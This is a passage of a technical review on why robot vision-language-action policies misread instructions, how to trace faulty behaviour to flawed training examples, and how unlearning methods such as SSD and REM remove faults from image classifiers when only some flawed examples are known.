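OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs the instruction when the scene makes the task obvious, but all three models depend on it when the scene doesn't. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) found the same pattern for OpenVLA-OFT when the instructions were unreadable. So these models can use language, but their training often does little to make them use it. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained on pictures alone succeeded in 44.6% of runs across 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that also received instructions.

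The fault appears when the instruction names an object other than the scene's original target. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept LIBERO-Object scenes unchanged but asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. Four policies still went for the original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the requested object in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, the model π0.5 went for the original target in 80.8% of trials, and GR00T N1.7 did so in 94.2%.

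The instruction still influences which familiar movement the robot makes, even when that movement doesn't fit the request. On LIBERO-Goal, Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.0% to 81.5% when random nouns replaced the objects in the instruction, and to 11.7% when an unrelated sentence replaced the whole instruction. Chen and colleagues examined 381 simulated runs of π0.5 with altered scenes or instructions. In 69% of them, it carried out a behaviour from its training, sometimes one that belonged to a different instruction. Its movement became incoherent in only 4%.

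The familiar object also seems to attract the robot. Fang and colleagues gave the three policies new instructions in familiar scenes, then repeated the test without the object from the original task. Average success rose from 20% to 40%.

### Telling the causes apart

One can't tell from a single wrong grasp which of these habits produced it. Suppose a robot takes the red cup when asked for the blue one. The red cup stands where the blue one stood in training, and a bowl also sits on the table in an unfamiliar position. Two changes to this setup would distinguish four simple explanations for the error.

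| What the policy has learned | Swap the cups, ask for the blue cup | Leave the cups, ask for the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue cup" means the red cup | Takes the red cup in its new position | Takes the bowl |
| "Blue cup" means a certain place | Goes to the same place and takes the blue cup | Goes to where the bowl stood in training |
| This scene means a certain place, whatever the instruction | Goes to the same place and takes the blue cup | Takes the red cup |
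| Red objects are the ones to take | Takes the red cup in its new position | Takes the red cup |

In two of these cases, swapping the cups makes the robot succeed by accident, so it is important to record where the gripper closes as well as whether the task succeeds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for six vision-language-action models in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. When they moved the requested object and put another in its place, five of the models almost always closed the gripper at the original location. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

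That result alone can't show whether the arm went there because of the scene or the instruction. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the scene fixed and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models still went to the location used in the scene's original task. π0, a variant of it and, in most trials, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been in training. The six models had behaved similarly in the previous test, but the first three had learned to choose a location from the scene, and the others mostly from the instruction.

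The positions need to be chosen carefully, because in some of these scenes the moved object stood where a different task's target had been in training, so a robot could reach it by repeating a movement it had learned. Excluding such cases reduced π0.5's count from 42 to 29. A similar overlap might explain why π0.5 seems to follow the scene in Jiang and colleagues' results but the instruction in Zhang and colleagues' results. If the original target now stands in the requested object's old place, a robot that goes to that place and a robot that goes for the original target will grasp the same object.

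Moving the target a short distance can't rule out that a robot has learned to reach for a place rather than an object. Chen and colleagues found that π0.5 could follow a target that they shifted by 10 cm. But when they swapped two objects and then shifted them, the arm followed whichever object was now near the target's old place in all nine trials. The model was using the camera to adjust its movement, but not to choose the object.

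Changing the instruction can also help confirm a diagnosis. If the robot behaves the same way without an instruction, it is probably choosing its action based on the scene. If it fails only with certain wordings, it may be misreading them. Engineers can also vary the starting scene more systematically, as *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) does to find features that a policy should not use.

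Real policies can combine several habits, and the same habit can have different internal causes. π0 and π0.5 both tend to return to an object's old position, but Zhang and colleagues found signs that only π0.5 still locates the moved object in the image. π0.5 may need only an edit that stops the habit from overriding that visual information, whereas π0 may first have to learn to find the object.

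## Finding the examples that taught the fault

Once engineers know what a model does wrong, they can look for the training examples responsible. Most methods give every example a score, and engineers then inspect, correct or delete those with the worst scores. Because flawed examples are usually rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly good examples.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 demonstrations are bad, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of the bad ones and 95% of the good ones. It flags 95 bad demonstrations and 5% of the 9,900 good ones, which is 495. So only 95 of its 590 flags are correct, or about one in six. If 1,000 of the demonstrations were bad, about two in three flags would be correct.

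How much the false alarms matter depends on what the engineers do with the flagged recordings. Watching 590 recordings takes far less time than watching 10,000. Deleting all 590 without watching them would remove 5% of the good data, which a large dataset can probably spare. But using them as the forget set for gradient ascent would train the policy to do worse on five good demonstrations for every bad one.

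### Disagreement between label and model

For labelled pictures, a simple score is how strongly a trained model disagrees with the recorded label. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared several versions of this score. One is the usual training loss for classifiers, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label y. Another is the logit margin,

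margin = (largest z among the other classes) − z for the recorded label,

where the z values are logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A positive margin means that the model prefers another class.

Loss and margin can rank pictures differently. Suppose two pictures are labelled "cat", and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.3 for both, so both have a loss of 1.20. For the first picture, it gives "dog" 0.6, and the margin is 0.69. For the second, it gives seven other animals 0.1 each, and the margin is −1.10. The model's top prediction for the first picture is "dog", which contradicts the label, but for the second it is still "cat", though with low probability.

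A network that trains for long enough can memorise wrong labels, which makes its loss on them small. Engineers can get around this in two ways. They can record the model's outputs throughout training, including the early stages when it has learned general patterns but few individual exceptions. Or they can use cross-validation, training several models, each without part of the data, and scoring every picture with a model that was not trained on it. Pickler and colleagues found that cross-validation, which takes more computation, was not consistently better. No method was best in every case, but the most reliable was to average the model's probabilities over the whole of training and then compute the logit margin.

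*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) finds wrong labels using the network's internal features instead of its final answer. The method fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class, then checks whether a picture fits another class better than the one it is labelled with. On several sets of medical images, it found more of the wrong labels than established methods, without a loss of precision. In one example, fine-tuning a network on the corrected data cut its test errors by 33.8%.

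Some datasets label objects with boxes or outlines instead of giving each picture one label. For these, *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a detector on deliberately introduced errors. It cautions that simulated errors probably don't cover every kind of real error.

### How many wrong labels this finds

The best recent evidence comes from ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, because people have relabelled them from scratch and found 11.1% of the original labels wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, flagged the pictures on which classifiers disagreed with the original label and counted how many of those labels were wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it and the 11.1% figure.

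| Rule for flagging a picture | Share of pictures flagged | Share of flagged pictures with a wrong label | Share of all wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 disagrees with the label | about 25% | 28% | about 63% |
| Four models all disagree | 10.8% | 41.4% | about 40% |
| 66 models all disagree | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% |

Stricter rules give more reliable flags but miss most of the errors. Even the loosest rule misses more than a third of the wrong labels, because the ResNet-50's predictions match them. ImageNet's training labels probably contain many of the same confusions as its validation labels, in which case the models have learned them.

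Of the pictures that all 66 models got wrong, 61% had wrong labels, 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and only 11% were simply hard, with a correct label and a single kind of object. These figures depend on who judges the labels. A second relabelling put the share of wrong labels in the whole set at 15.7%, and the two relabellings agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of pictures.

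Engineers will often start unlearning when they have found only a small share of the flawed examples. According to Schoepf and colleagues, methods designed for a fully known forget set can fail suddenly as this share, called the discovery rate, falls.

### When a whole group shares the fault

A wrong label produces a high loss only if the rest of the data taught the model to predict something else. Suppose a clerk labels 500 smeared pictures of undamaged parcels "damaged". The pictures most similar to each of these have the same wrong label, so the model learns to predict "damaged" and the loss is low. If the mistakes were scattered, similar pictures with correct labels would outnumber them, and the loss would be higher.

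Ordinary cross-validation doesn't solve this. If each model's training leaves out a random tenth of the data, it still includes about 450 of the 500 pictures. Leaving out one whole camera at a time would work better, because a model that had never seen the smeared pictures wouldn't have learned to classify those parcels as damaged. This requires a record of which camera took each picture and some reason to think the flawed pictures came from the same camera.

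In the original parcel example, the labels are all correct, and a filter based on loss could make the fault worse. A sound-looking parcel got a 5% probability of damage through a clean lens and about 65% through a smeared one. If its label is "sound", its loss is 0.05 with the clean lens and 1.06 with the smeared one. The filter would therefore tend to delete pictures of sound parcels taken through the smeared lens, which are the examples that discourage the shortcut.

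### Influence functions

To find examples that look normal, one can start from the fault and work backwards. An influence function estimates how much a single training example affects a result that the engineer chooses. For the parcel model, that result could be the average probability of "damaged" for a set of sound parcels photographed through a smear. Call it f. The influence of a training example (x, y) is

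I(x, y) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ; x, y).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last term gives the change in weights that would most increase the loss on this example. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the last term by −H⁻¹ gives the shift in the trained weights if the example counted for slightly more, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in f.

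An example normally has a weight of 1/n in training, so removing it should change f by about −I/n. This approximates the result of retraining without the example by treating the removal as a tiny change in weight and extrapolating linearly from the current model.

To check the method on the cup demonstrations, suppose the whole policy is one number, the release position, and training minimises half the squared error. With 100 releases on target and 30 at 6 cm to the left, the policy learns the average, 1.385 cm to the left. The estimated effect of removing a demonstration with release position y is (1.385 − y)/130. For one flawed demonstration that is −0.0355 cm, and retraining gives −0.0358 cm. For all 30, the estimates add up to −1.07 cm, but retraining gives −1.38 cm. The estimate is almost exact for one demonstration but 23% too small for all 30, because each estimate assumes that the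 other flawed demonstrations are still in the training set.

Neural networks add further errors. The formula assumes that training ended at a proper minimum of the loss, which is often untrue. H also has a row and a column for every weight, so nobody computes it in full for a large model. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses TRAK, which compresses the gradients with random projections and replaces H with a simpler approximation.

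An example that scores as harmful may still be worth keeping. Smeared pictures of damaged parcels would score as harmful here because they sustain the shortcut, but balancing them with smeared pictures of sound parcels may be better than deleting them.

### Models fitted to many retrainings

A datamodel estimates the effect of each example from actual retraining. Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, describe the basic procedure. Engineers draw many random subsets of the data, train a model on each, and measure how well each model performs. They then fit a formula that predicts performance from the contents of the subset S:

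predicted performance = Σ τ(i), summed over the examples i in S.

Least squares fits τ to the measured results. Each τ(i) is roughly the average performance of the models trained on example i minus that of the models trained without it.

Training many models on random subsets of the data avoids the assumptions about H, but the effect of one example is hard to distinguish from random variation between models. Suppose performance varies by 5 percentage points from model to model, and each of 10,000 models trains on a random tenth of the data. The estimate for a single example then has a standard error of about 0.17 points, too large to detect an effect of 0.1 points. Dass and colleagues therefore score short segments or whole demonstrations instead of single frames. Grouping the data by teacher could similarly help trace a behaviour to one of several people.

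Training 10,000 models is feasible only if they are small. For simple policies on MetaWorld, a set of 50 simulated tasks, it took eight hours on eight A100 processors, and the same policies could be reused for all 50 tasks. For larger policies, Dass and colleagues differentiate through the training process to see how the final result would change if each example counted for slightly more. They do this for only the last 100 steps of a training run, and it takes three to five times as long as ordinary training.

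Datamodels could also help set a stopping point for gradient ascent, which has no natural one. Georgiev, Park and colleagues point out that the loss on a forgotten example should rise only to the level it would have in a model retrained without the forget set. A datamodel could estimate that level because it predicts the retrained model's outputs.

### Learning from a demonstrator's corrections

The person who taught a robot often corrects its mistakes, which gives another clue to which examples were bad. In *Unlearning from Demonstration*, Sullivan, ElMolla and colleagues (2013) used these corrections to find and delete bad examples.

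*RoboPatriots* (Freelan, Wicke and colleagues, 2015) describes how a group at George Mason University trained football-playing robots with a system called HiTAB. The trainer steers a robot by choosing behaviours such as walking forward or kicking. At each switch, the robot stores what it was doing, what it sensed and what the trainer chose next. It learns from these samples when to switch behaviours on its own. The trainer then watches the robot play and intervenes when it makes a mistake, which creates new samples. Because most samples are recorded at switches, there are few of them, so one wrong sample can decide what the robot does in many situations.

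A robot may need correcting because an earlier training sample was wrong or because no sample covered its situation. Suppose it tries to kick a ball that is two metres away. If an earlier sample shows a kick at about that distance, the trainer probably made a mistake, and deleting the sample should help. If the nearest sample is a kick at 20 cm, that sample is fine, and the robot just needs the correction added as a new sample. The algorithms of Sullivan and colleagues try to distinguish these cases and consider deletion only in the first. DAgger adds the correction in both cases and leaves the mistaken sample in the data.

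Sullivan (2015) says in *Hierarchical Multiagent Learning from Demonstration* that the football work led to several algorithms for correcting demonstrator error automatically. The 2013 tests, however, used general-purpose datasets and simple classifiers such as decision trees and nearest neighbours. With nearest neighbours, the samples responsible for a decision are the closest ones. In a neural network, every example has some effect on the shared weights, so finding the responsible ones requires estimating each example's influence.

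### Tracing failures with CUPID

The obvious choice of f for a robot is its success rate, but success depends on what happens in the physical world, and one can't differentiate that directly. CUPID, the method of Agia and colleagues, uses a standard result from reinforcement learning to avoid the problem. The engineers run the policy several times and record whether each run succeeded. For each action in a run, they estimate how much each step of a demonstration raised the probability of that action. The demonstration's score is

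score = average over runs of (R / T) · Σ (influence of each of its steps on each action in the run),

where R is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and T is the number of steps. A demonstration gets a low score if it encouraged the actions taken in failed runs. The engineers delete the lowest-scoring demonstrations and train again.

Agia and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with 120 to 160 demonstrations per task, using 25 runs to compute the scores and 25 to test each new policy. Every demonstration completed the task, so checking for failures would have found nothing.

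In one task the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations it slid the bin, and in the rest it picked the bin up. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. Policies trained on demonstrations selected with CUPID succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs, about as often as policies trained on data the researchers chose knowing which strategy each demonstration used.

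In a second task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. Both movements were equally common in the data, but the horizontal one usually appeared with a white background. The original policy learned a shortcut from this. In front of a white background, it often pulled horizontally even with a book on top. CUPID gave low scores to horizontal pulls with a white background, and removing some of them raised successes from 11 of 25 runs (44%) to 21 of 25 (84%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This is the robot result closest to the parcel problem, because the examples that caused the fault were themselves correct.

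Methods that score demonstrations by their apparent quality did badly on both tasks. Picking up the bin was a better strategy than sliding it, but these methods scored it lower because it involves more varied movements. In simulated tasks with human ratings of quality, choosing the highest-rated demonstrations didn't always produce the best policy either.

The deletions also helped when Agia and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on the remaining data, even though the scores came from smaller policies. Engineers might therefore be able to find flawed data with a small model and use the results to repair a larger one. But scoring takes about as much computation as training, and the method doesn't determine how many demonstrations to delete. It also adds up individual scores as if the demonstrations didn't interact, which was the source of the 23% error in the cup example. The test runs also have to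 include the conditions that bring out the fault. If no run in the book task had used the white background, it would have caused no failures to trace.

### Choosing data with DataMIL

DataMIL, the method of Dass and colleagues, mainly addresses a different problem, picking out the part of a large, mixed dataset that helps with a new task. It doesn't need test runs, because it uses the policy's loss on a few held-out demonstrations of the task instead of measured success. In simulation, policies trained on data chosen this way were only slightly worse than those trained on data chosen by measured success.

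One DataMIL experiment resembles a search for bad examples. The MetaWorld dataset combined expert demonstrations with about three times as much data from a learning agent that usually failed. Selecting the examples that looked most similar to the new task brought in many poor actions. DataMIL mostly avoided them, and average success was about 10% higher than with the best alternative.

On real robots, Dass and colleagues used DataMIL to select 1% or less of a large public collection, and the resulting policies succeeded in 61.0% of trials on average, compared with 40.0% for the next best selection method. Each setting had only 14 to 39 trials, each method had one training run, and another method did better on the simplest task (57.1% against 50.0%). In ten simulated LIBERO tasks, DataMIL's advantage shrank to 1.4 percentage points (37.8% against 36.4%), and it was best on only two of the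 ten.

The highest- and lowest-ranked recordings often looked alike and came from the same robot or source dataset. That makes sense for a fault such as reaching for the wrong cup, where the pictures match and only the movement differs, so people can't easily spot harmful recordings by how the scene looks.

Held-out loss can hide harmful examples if the held-out demonstrations contain the same error or misleading cue as the training data, because those examples will then reduce the loss and score well. The causal confusion experiments showed that a policy can predict recorded actions better and still drive worse. To find a fault this way, engineers need held-out demonstrations in which following the faulty habit gives the wrong action.

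### Detecting a defect is not the same as fixing the policy

CUPID and DataMIL take a lot of computation, so a score that takes less computation and uses only the recordings would be attractive. Bedi tested whether such scores improve the policy in three simulation studies, using demonstrations in which the gripper opens too early and drops the object.

The studies measure detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen clean demonstration scores better than a randomly chosen defective one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means the score ranks defective demonstrations above clean ones more often than not.

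*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) compared the early release with milder defects such as shaky movement, with 40% of the demonstrations defective in each case. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, found the milder defects almost perfectly (AUROC 0.97). Filtering with it raised success from 55.3% to 71.3%, close to the 72.0% for clean data, though results varied widely between training runs. On the early release, the same detector was barely better than guessing (0.54). The only scores that worked there used the path of the arm as well as its actions. The best of them (0.86) compared each demonstration with its nearest neighbours and raised success from 36.0% to 48.0%, against 62.7% for clean data. Another had a fairly similar AUROC (0.76) but raised success to only 37.3%.

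The second study, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), used a more realistic simulator and a dataset with a much higher share of defective demonstrations (64 of 80). For each metric, Bedi kept the 60 best-scoring demonstrations and trained three policies on them.

| Metric | What scores well | AUROC | Average success of the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper timing | Opening the gripper late | 0.804 | 13.3% |
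| Ensemble | Smooth movement and late opening | 0.761 | 91.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | Closeness to similar clean demonstrations | 0.712 | 58.9% |
| Trajectory alignment | Similarity to the average clean demonstration | 0.638 | 90.0% |
| Smoothness | Smooth movement | 0.447 | 63.3% |
| Isolation forest | Actions that are not outliers | 0.440 | 3.3% |
| Entropy | Little variation in the actions | 0.280 | 77.8% |
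| No filtering | | | 3.3% |
| Only the 16 clean demonstrations | | | 93.3% |

Detection and success were practically unrelated across the seven metrics, with a rank correlation of about 0.07. The best detector produced the second-worst policies, ahead of only the isolation forest, although its policies are called the worst in the abstract. The metric with the lowest AUROC raised success to 77.8%.

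The design explains part of this. Only 16 demonstrations were clean, so even a perfect detector choosing 60 would have kept 44 defective ones, or 73% of the training set. Success must have depended on which defective demonstrations remained, or on chance in training. Bedi found that selecting by gripper timing kept the defective demonstrations with the latest releases. But the results for nearest neighbours had a standard deviation of 41.7 percentage points over three policies, so much of the ranking could change with more runs. The study is good evidence that a high detection score doesn't guarantee a better policy, but it only weakly supports choosing one metric over another.

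Bedi also found a flaw in how people test detectors. The defective recordings ran to the time limit of 500 steps, while successful ones ended after about 325, and five of the seven metrics had largely been measuring this difference in length. Before Bedi corrected for it, four of the five separated the two groups perfectly and the other, smoothness, nearly did (AUROC 0.979). After Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, their AUROCs fell to between 0.44 and 0.76.

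In practice, demonstration length might be a good way to find dropped bowls, and so would checking whether the bowl reached the plate. Bedi's defect isn't one of the hard cases, which are demonstrations that finish normally but still teach a fault, like those in the CUPID experiments.

In the third study, *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, Bedi split each recording into four phases, because the early release happens while the arm is lifting the object. Bedi then chose the metric that seemed to work best for each phase and averaged the four rankings. Over five training runs, this gave average success rates of 86.0%, 78.0% and 22.7% on three tasks. Using one metric in all four phases gave 91.3%, 83.3% and 48.0%. Bedi argues that three of the phases contain no defect, so their rankings dilute the useful one.

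That may be right for two of the tasks, but on the second task the metric chosen for the lifting phase was entropy, not gripper timing, so there may have been little useful signal to dilute. Chance also played a large part. In five runs on that task, policies trained with a single metric applied to the whole recording succeeded in 90%, 3%, 0%, 97% and 100% of trials. Their average, 58.0%, was below the 64.0% for policies trained with no filtering.

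## Removing flawed examples from a vision model when only some are known

When the discovery rate is below 100%, some flawed examples stay in the retain set, which changes what an edit should aim for and which methods can work.

### Why retraining stops being the standard

If the retain set still contains flawed examples, a model retrained on it can relearn the fault. An edit that perfectly matches that retrained model will then reproduce the fault too.

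Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers have been using one word for two problems. Untraining removes the effect of the particular examples in the forget set F. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes the whole behaviour those examples represent. If B is the set of all the flawed examples in the training data D, the targets are

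untraining: a model trained on D without F,

unlearning: a model trained on D without B.

The two models are the same only when F contains everything in B. Researchers who planted a fault themselves can train the second model and compare edited models with it, but a company can't because it doesn't know what else is in B.

The difference between the targets depends on how common the fault is. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a forget set of two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still recognises circles, because the data contain plenty of others, but fails on the star, because few other stars remain. Similarly, a model retrained without the known examples of a smear can still learn it if hundreds of other pictures contain it, but would not learn an isolated labelling slip once that example is removed.

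Goel and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes and 50,000 training pictures each. They introduced two kinds of fault. For the first, they turned about three pixels white in the bottom right corner of 500 pictures and labelled all 500 as the same class. The trained model then assigns new pictures with this mark, which security researchers call a trigger, to that class. For the second, they swapped the labels of half the pictures in each of two similar classes. This mislabelled 5,000 pictures of cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and 500 pictures of maples and oaks in CIFAR-100.

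Goel and colleagues then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the flawed pictures, and tested the resulting models on new pictures that had the trigger or came from the two swapped classes. Retraining did not help against the trigger even when 80% of the flawed pictures were known. Removing those 400 pictures left 100, which made up only 0.2% of the remaining data. In a smaller version of the experiment, they planted the trigger in just 100 pictures from the start and saw similar trends, so 100 examples can be enough to teach a model this fault.

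Deleting some of the trigger pictures doesn't make the pattern any less reliable. All the pictures with a white corner that remain still carry the same label, and the model needs only enough of them to pick up the rule. Swapped labels behave differently. Before any deletion, a cat picture is as likely to carry the label "dog" as "cat". At a discovery rate d, the share of the remaining cat pictures with the correct label is

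1 / (2 − d),

which is 50% when nothing has been found, 67% when half has, and 83% at a discovery rate of 80%. Retraining on these data improved steadily as more of the swapped pictures came to light.

For a regular fault, the number of examples left can matter more than the share found. If a clerk wrongly labels 1,000 smeared pictures "damaged" and the company finds 90% of them, 100 are left, as many as in the smaller trigger experiment. It is not known how many smeared pictures a model needs to learn the fault.

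Goel and colleagues point to results in learning theory suggesting that it may be impossible to use the known flawed examples to find the rest when the known sample is small and the flaw is subtle. Their 500 flawed pictures each consist of 3,072 numbers. A smeared lens is easier to deal with if the company has recorded which camera took each picture. It can then remove everything from that camera, and retraining works again because nearly all the flawed pictures have been found.

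Fine-tuning on the retain set failed to remove the trigger's effect, for the same reason as retraining. SCRUB, which alternates between gradient ascent on the forget set and training on the retain set, also failed. But it did well on PCam, a set of tissue scans with only two labels, even when few of the flawed scans had been found. With two labels, pushing the model away from the wrong label moves it toward the correct one. The parcel model also has two labels, so edits based on gradient ascent may suit it better than the ten-class results suggest.

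### Selective Synaptic Dampening

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), removed the trigger after Goel and colleagues revealed just 10% of the flawed pictures (50 of 500). *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduced SSD, which shrinks the weights that are unusually important to the forget set, without further training.

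The first step is to estimate how much each weight matters to a set of examples S. For weight i, this is

m(i; S) = average over S of (∂ log p(y | x; θ) / ∂θᵢ)²,

where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. If a small change in the weight would change that probability a lot, m is large. (These values form the diagonal of a matrix known as the Fisher information. They stand in for the second derivatives of the loss, which take far more computation.) Engineers calculate m for the whole training set D and for the forget set F.

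SSD then selects the weights for which

m(i; F) > α · m(i; D),

and multiplies each of them by

min(λ · m(i; D) / m(i; F), 1).

The engineer chooses α, which sets how specialised to the forget set a weight must be before SSD changes it, and λ, which sets how strongly SSD shrinks it. Suppose α is 10 and λ is 1. A weight that matters 50 times as much to the forget set as to the data overall shrinks to 2% of its value. One that matters 12 times as much shrinks to about 8%, and one that matters three times as much stays the same.

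Foster and colleagues developed this rule from a cruder one, which zeroed every weight that had any importance to the forget set. That would erase the fault, but also nearly everything else the model had learned, because most weights matter at least slightly to most pictures. The threshold α protects the shared weights. The rule shrinks the others in proportion, so a weight just over the threshold shrinks less than one far above it.

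SSD suits a fault that is stored in a few weights. Pictures with the same trigger presumably rely on the same weights, the ones that respond to a white corner and connect it to the wrong class, so SSD can find nearly the same weights from 50 pictures as from 500. SSD also never trains on the retain set, so the 450 undiscovered pictures there cannot reintroduce the fault.

Goel and colleagues checked this explanation by comparing the importance ratios for their two faults. A few weights had ratios as high as 800 for the trigger, but none reached 200 for the swapped classes. The confusion between cats and dogs seems to be spread over many weights that the model also uses for correctly labelled pictures. SSD did not reduce this confusion at any discovery rate.

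SSD took 1.8 minutes, compared with 50 for retraining, and it can work without the training data once m(i; D) has been saved. But when Goel and colleagues used it against the trigger, accuracy on unaffected pictures fell by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, from 90.5%, and by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, from 73.8%. The result depended heavily on α and λ, and they tried 50 combinations. To choose among them without knowing the correct labels, they averaged the model's validation accuracy and the share of the forget set for which its prediction had changed, though a changed prediction could still be wrong.

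The test was also generous in one respect, because everything in the forget set really was flawed. Suppose instead that the forget set comes from the detector described earlier, with 95 bad examples among 590 flagged ones. A weight that matters 50 times as much as usual to the bad examples, and the usual amount to the good ones, gets an average ratio of

(95 × 50 + 495 × 1) / 590 ≈ 8.9.

With α at 10, SSD would now leave this weight unchanged. A lower α would select it, but probably also more of the weights that healthy predictions depend on. Goel and colleagues list false alarms as a complication for later work. They also drew the known examples at random from the flawed ones, whereas a real search tends to find the most obvious cases.

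### Discovery rate and regularity

The discovery rate alone doesn't predict which method will work. SSD removed the trigger at 10% but couldn't separate the swapped classes even at 100%. Schoepf and colleagues add a second dimension, regularity, which is how much the flawed examples have in common. They recommend measuring it with the consistency score, which is how often models trained without an example still predict its recorded label. A cat randomly mislabelled "lorry" scores low because no other picture would lead a model to that label, while a picture with the trigger scores high because the other trigger pictures link the trigger to the same label.

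Schoepf and colleagues tested the first three faults in the table. The row for the lens mark is an inference.

| Fault | What the flawed examples share | Regularity | If a fifth of them stay in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | Nothing | Low | The model learns those wrong labels, with little effect on other pictures |
| Two swapped classes | The pair of classes | Medium | The model still partly confuses the two classes |
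| Trigger | The same mark and the same label | High | The whole fault can return |
| Lens mark on wrongly labelled pictures | A similar mark and the same label | Probably high | The whole fault can probably return |

A smear resembles the trigger because it stays in the same place and, in the careless clerk example, always comes with the wrong label "damaged". It is less uniform than the trigger because its brightness varies with the lighting and the parcel partly shows through. Correctly labelled pictures taken through the same lens would also weaken the rule. In the original parcel example, every label is correct, so there are no flawed examples to put in a forget set, and any repair has to target the cue itself.

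Schoepf and colleagues found that earlier methods each did well in one part of this space and failed elsewhere. Potion, a successor to SSD, alters more and more weights until the model stops predicting the recorded labels for the forget set. This works for a trigger, whose effects share a location in the network, but random mislabels have no common location, so Potion keeps altering weights and ruins the model.

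Example-tied dropout, by contrast, handles random mislabels better than triggers, but it has to be in place before training starts. Every picture passes through one shared part of the network, and each also gets its own random selection of neurons in a second part, where the network can store details specific to that picture. Discarding the second part after training removes many random mislabels without anyone having to find them. A trigger survives because the network learns it in the shared part, like any other useful pattern.

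### Redirection for Erasing Memory

Schoepf and colleagues designed Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM) to handle all three faults. It uses the retain set to keep the model accurate, and tries to confine the effect of any unidentified flawed examples in that set to a part of the network that can be discarded.

The engineer first adds new neurons with random weights to each layer. The next step removes the fault from the original part of the network using only the forget set, so that undiscovered examples can't interfere. For this, REM uses negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler form of gradient ascent that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) developed for language models in *Negative Preference Optimization*. It minimises

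(2/β) · average over F of log(1 + (p / p₀)^β),

where p is the probability the model now gives to the unwanted answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before the edit, and β is a positive number. Differentiating this shows that each example pushes in the same direction as in gradient ascent, but with its strength multiplied by

2(p / p₀)^β / (1 + (p / p₀)^β).

With β = 1, the multiplier starts at 1 and drops to 0.18 when the probability has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, and to 0.02 when it has fallen to a hundredth. Examples that the model has already unlearned therefore have almost no effect on further updates, whereas gradient ascent keeps giving them full weight. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model collapses exponentially more slowly with NPO than with gradient ascent. When they tried to make a language model forget biographies of invented authors, methods based on gradient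 ascent already struggled to forget 10% of the data, while NPO achieved reasonable results with 50%.

REM's version uses the classification loss instead of the probabilities. It stops when the model gives the recorded label for fewer than 20% of the forget set, whereas gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point. The threshold should be above the rate expected from guessing, which is 10% with ten classes. The parcel model has two labels, so its rate is 50% and the company would need a higher threshold.

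Removing the fault this way lowers accuracy somewhat, so the third step restores it by training on all the data, including the flawed pictures. Each picture passes through the whole original network and a random 20% of the added neurons. The pictures in the forget set all share the same 20%, so those neurons learn the fault strongly and carry it. Meanwhile, REM keeps applying NPO to the original part. Finally, the engineer discards the added neurons and keeps the original network as the repaired model.

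Each undiscovered flawed picture is assigned its own random selection of neurons. If the channel contains 20 of 100 added neurons, the picture will pass through about four of those 20. These four already produce the wrong label when they detect the trigger, which weakens the training signal that would teach the original network to do the same. According to Schoepf and colleagues, this partial overlap is also REM's main limitation, since a better way of assigning neurons would send more of the hidden flawed pictures through the channel.

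They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 flawed pictures and a ResNet-9, a small image classifier. The "healed" score in the table is the share of the flawed training pictures that the model assigns to their true class. The figures are percentages averaged over the three faults and ten discovery rates from 10% to 100%.

| Method | Healed, half-size network | Accuracy on clean test pictures, half-size network | Healed, full-size network | Accuracy on clean test pictures, full-size network |
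|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 | 65.4 | 91.3 |
| NPO alone | 64.8 | 87.6 | 54.5 | 87.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 | 52.0 | 85.9 |
| Retraining | 53.6 | 90.5 | 44.1 | 91.5 |
| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 | 46.8 | 55.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 49.1 | 90.7 | 38.8 | 91.6 |
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 | 15.2 | 90.9 |

REM healed far more than retraining and was about as accurate on clean pictures, but its headline figure of 81% comes from the half-size network. A smaller network has less room to memorise wrong labels, and halving the network's size raised the healed score from 15% to 35% before any unlearning. For a company that has already trained a full-size model, the relevant figure is 65%.

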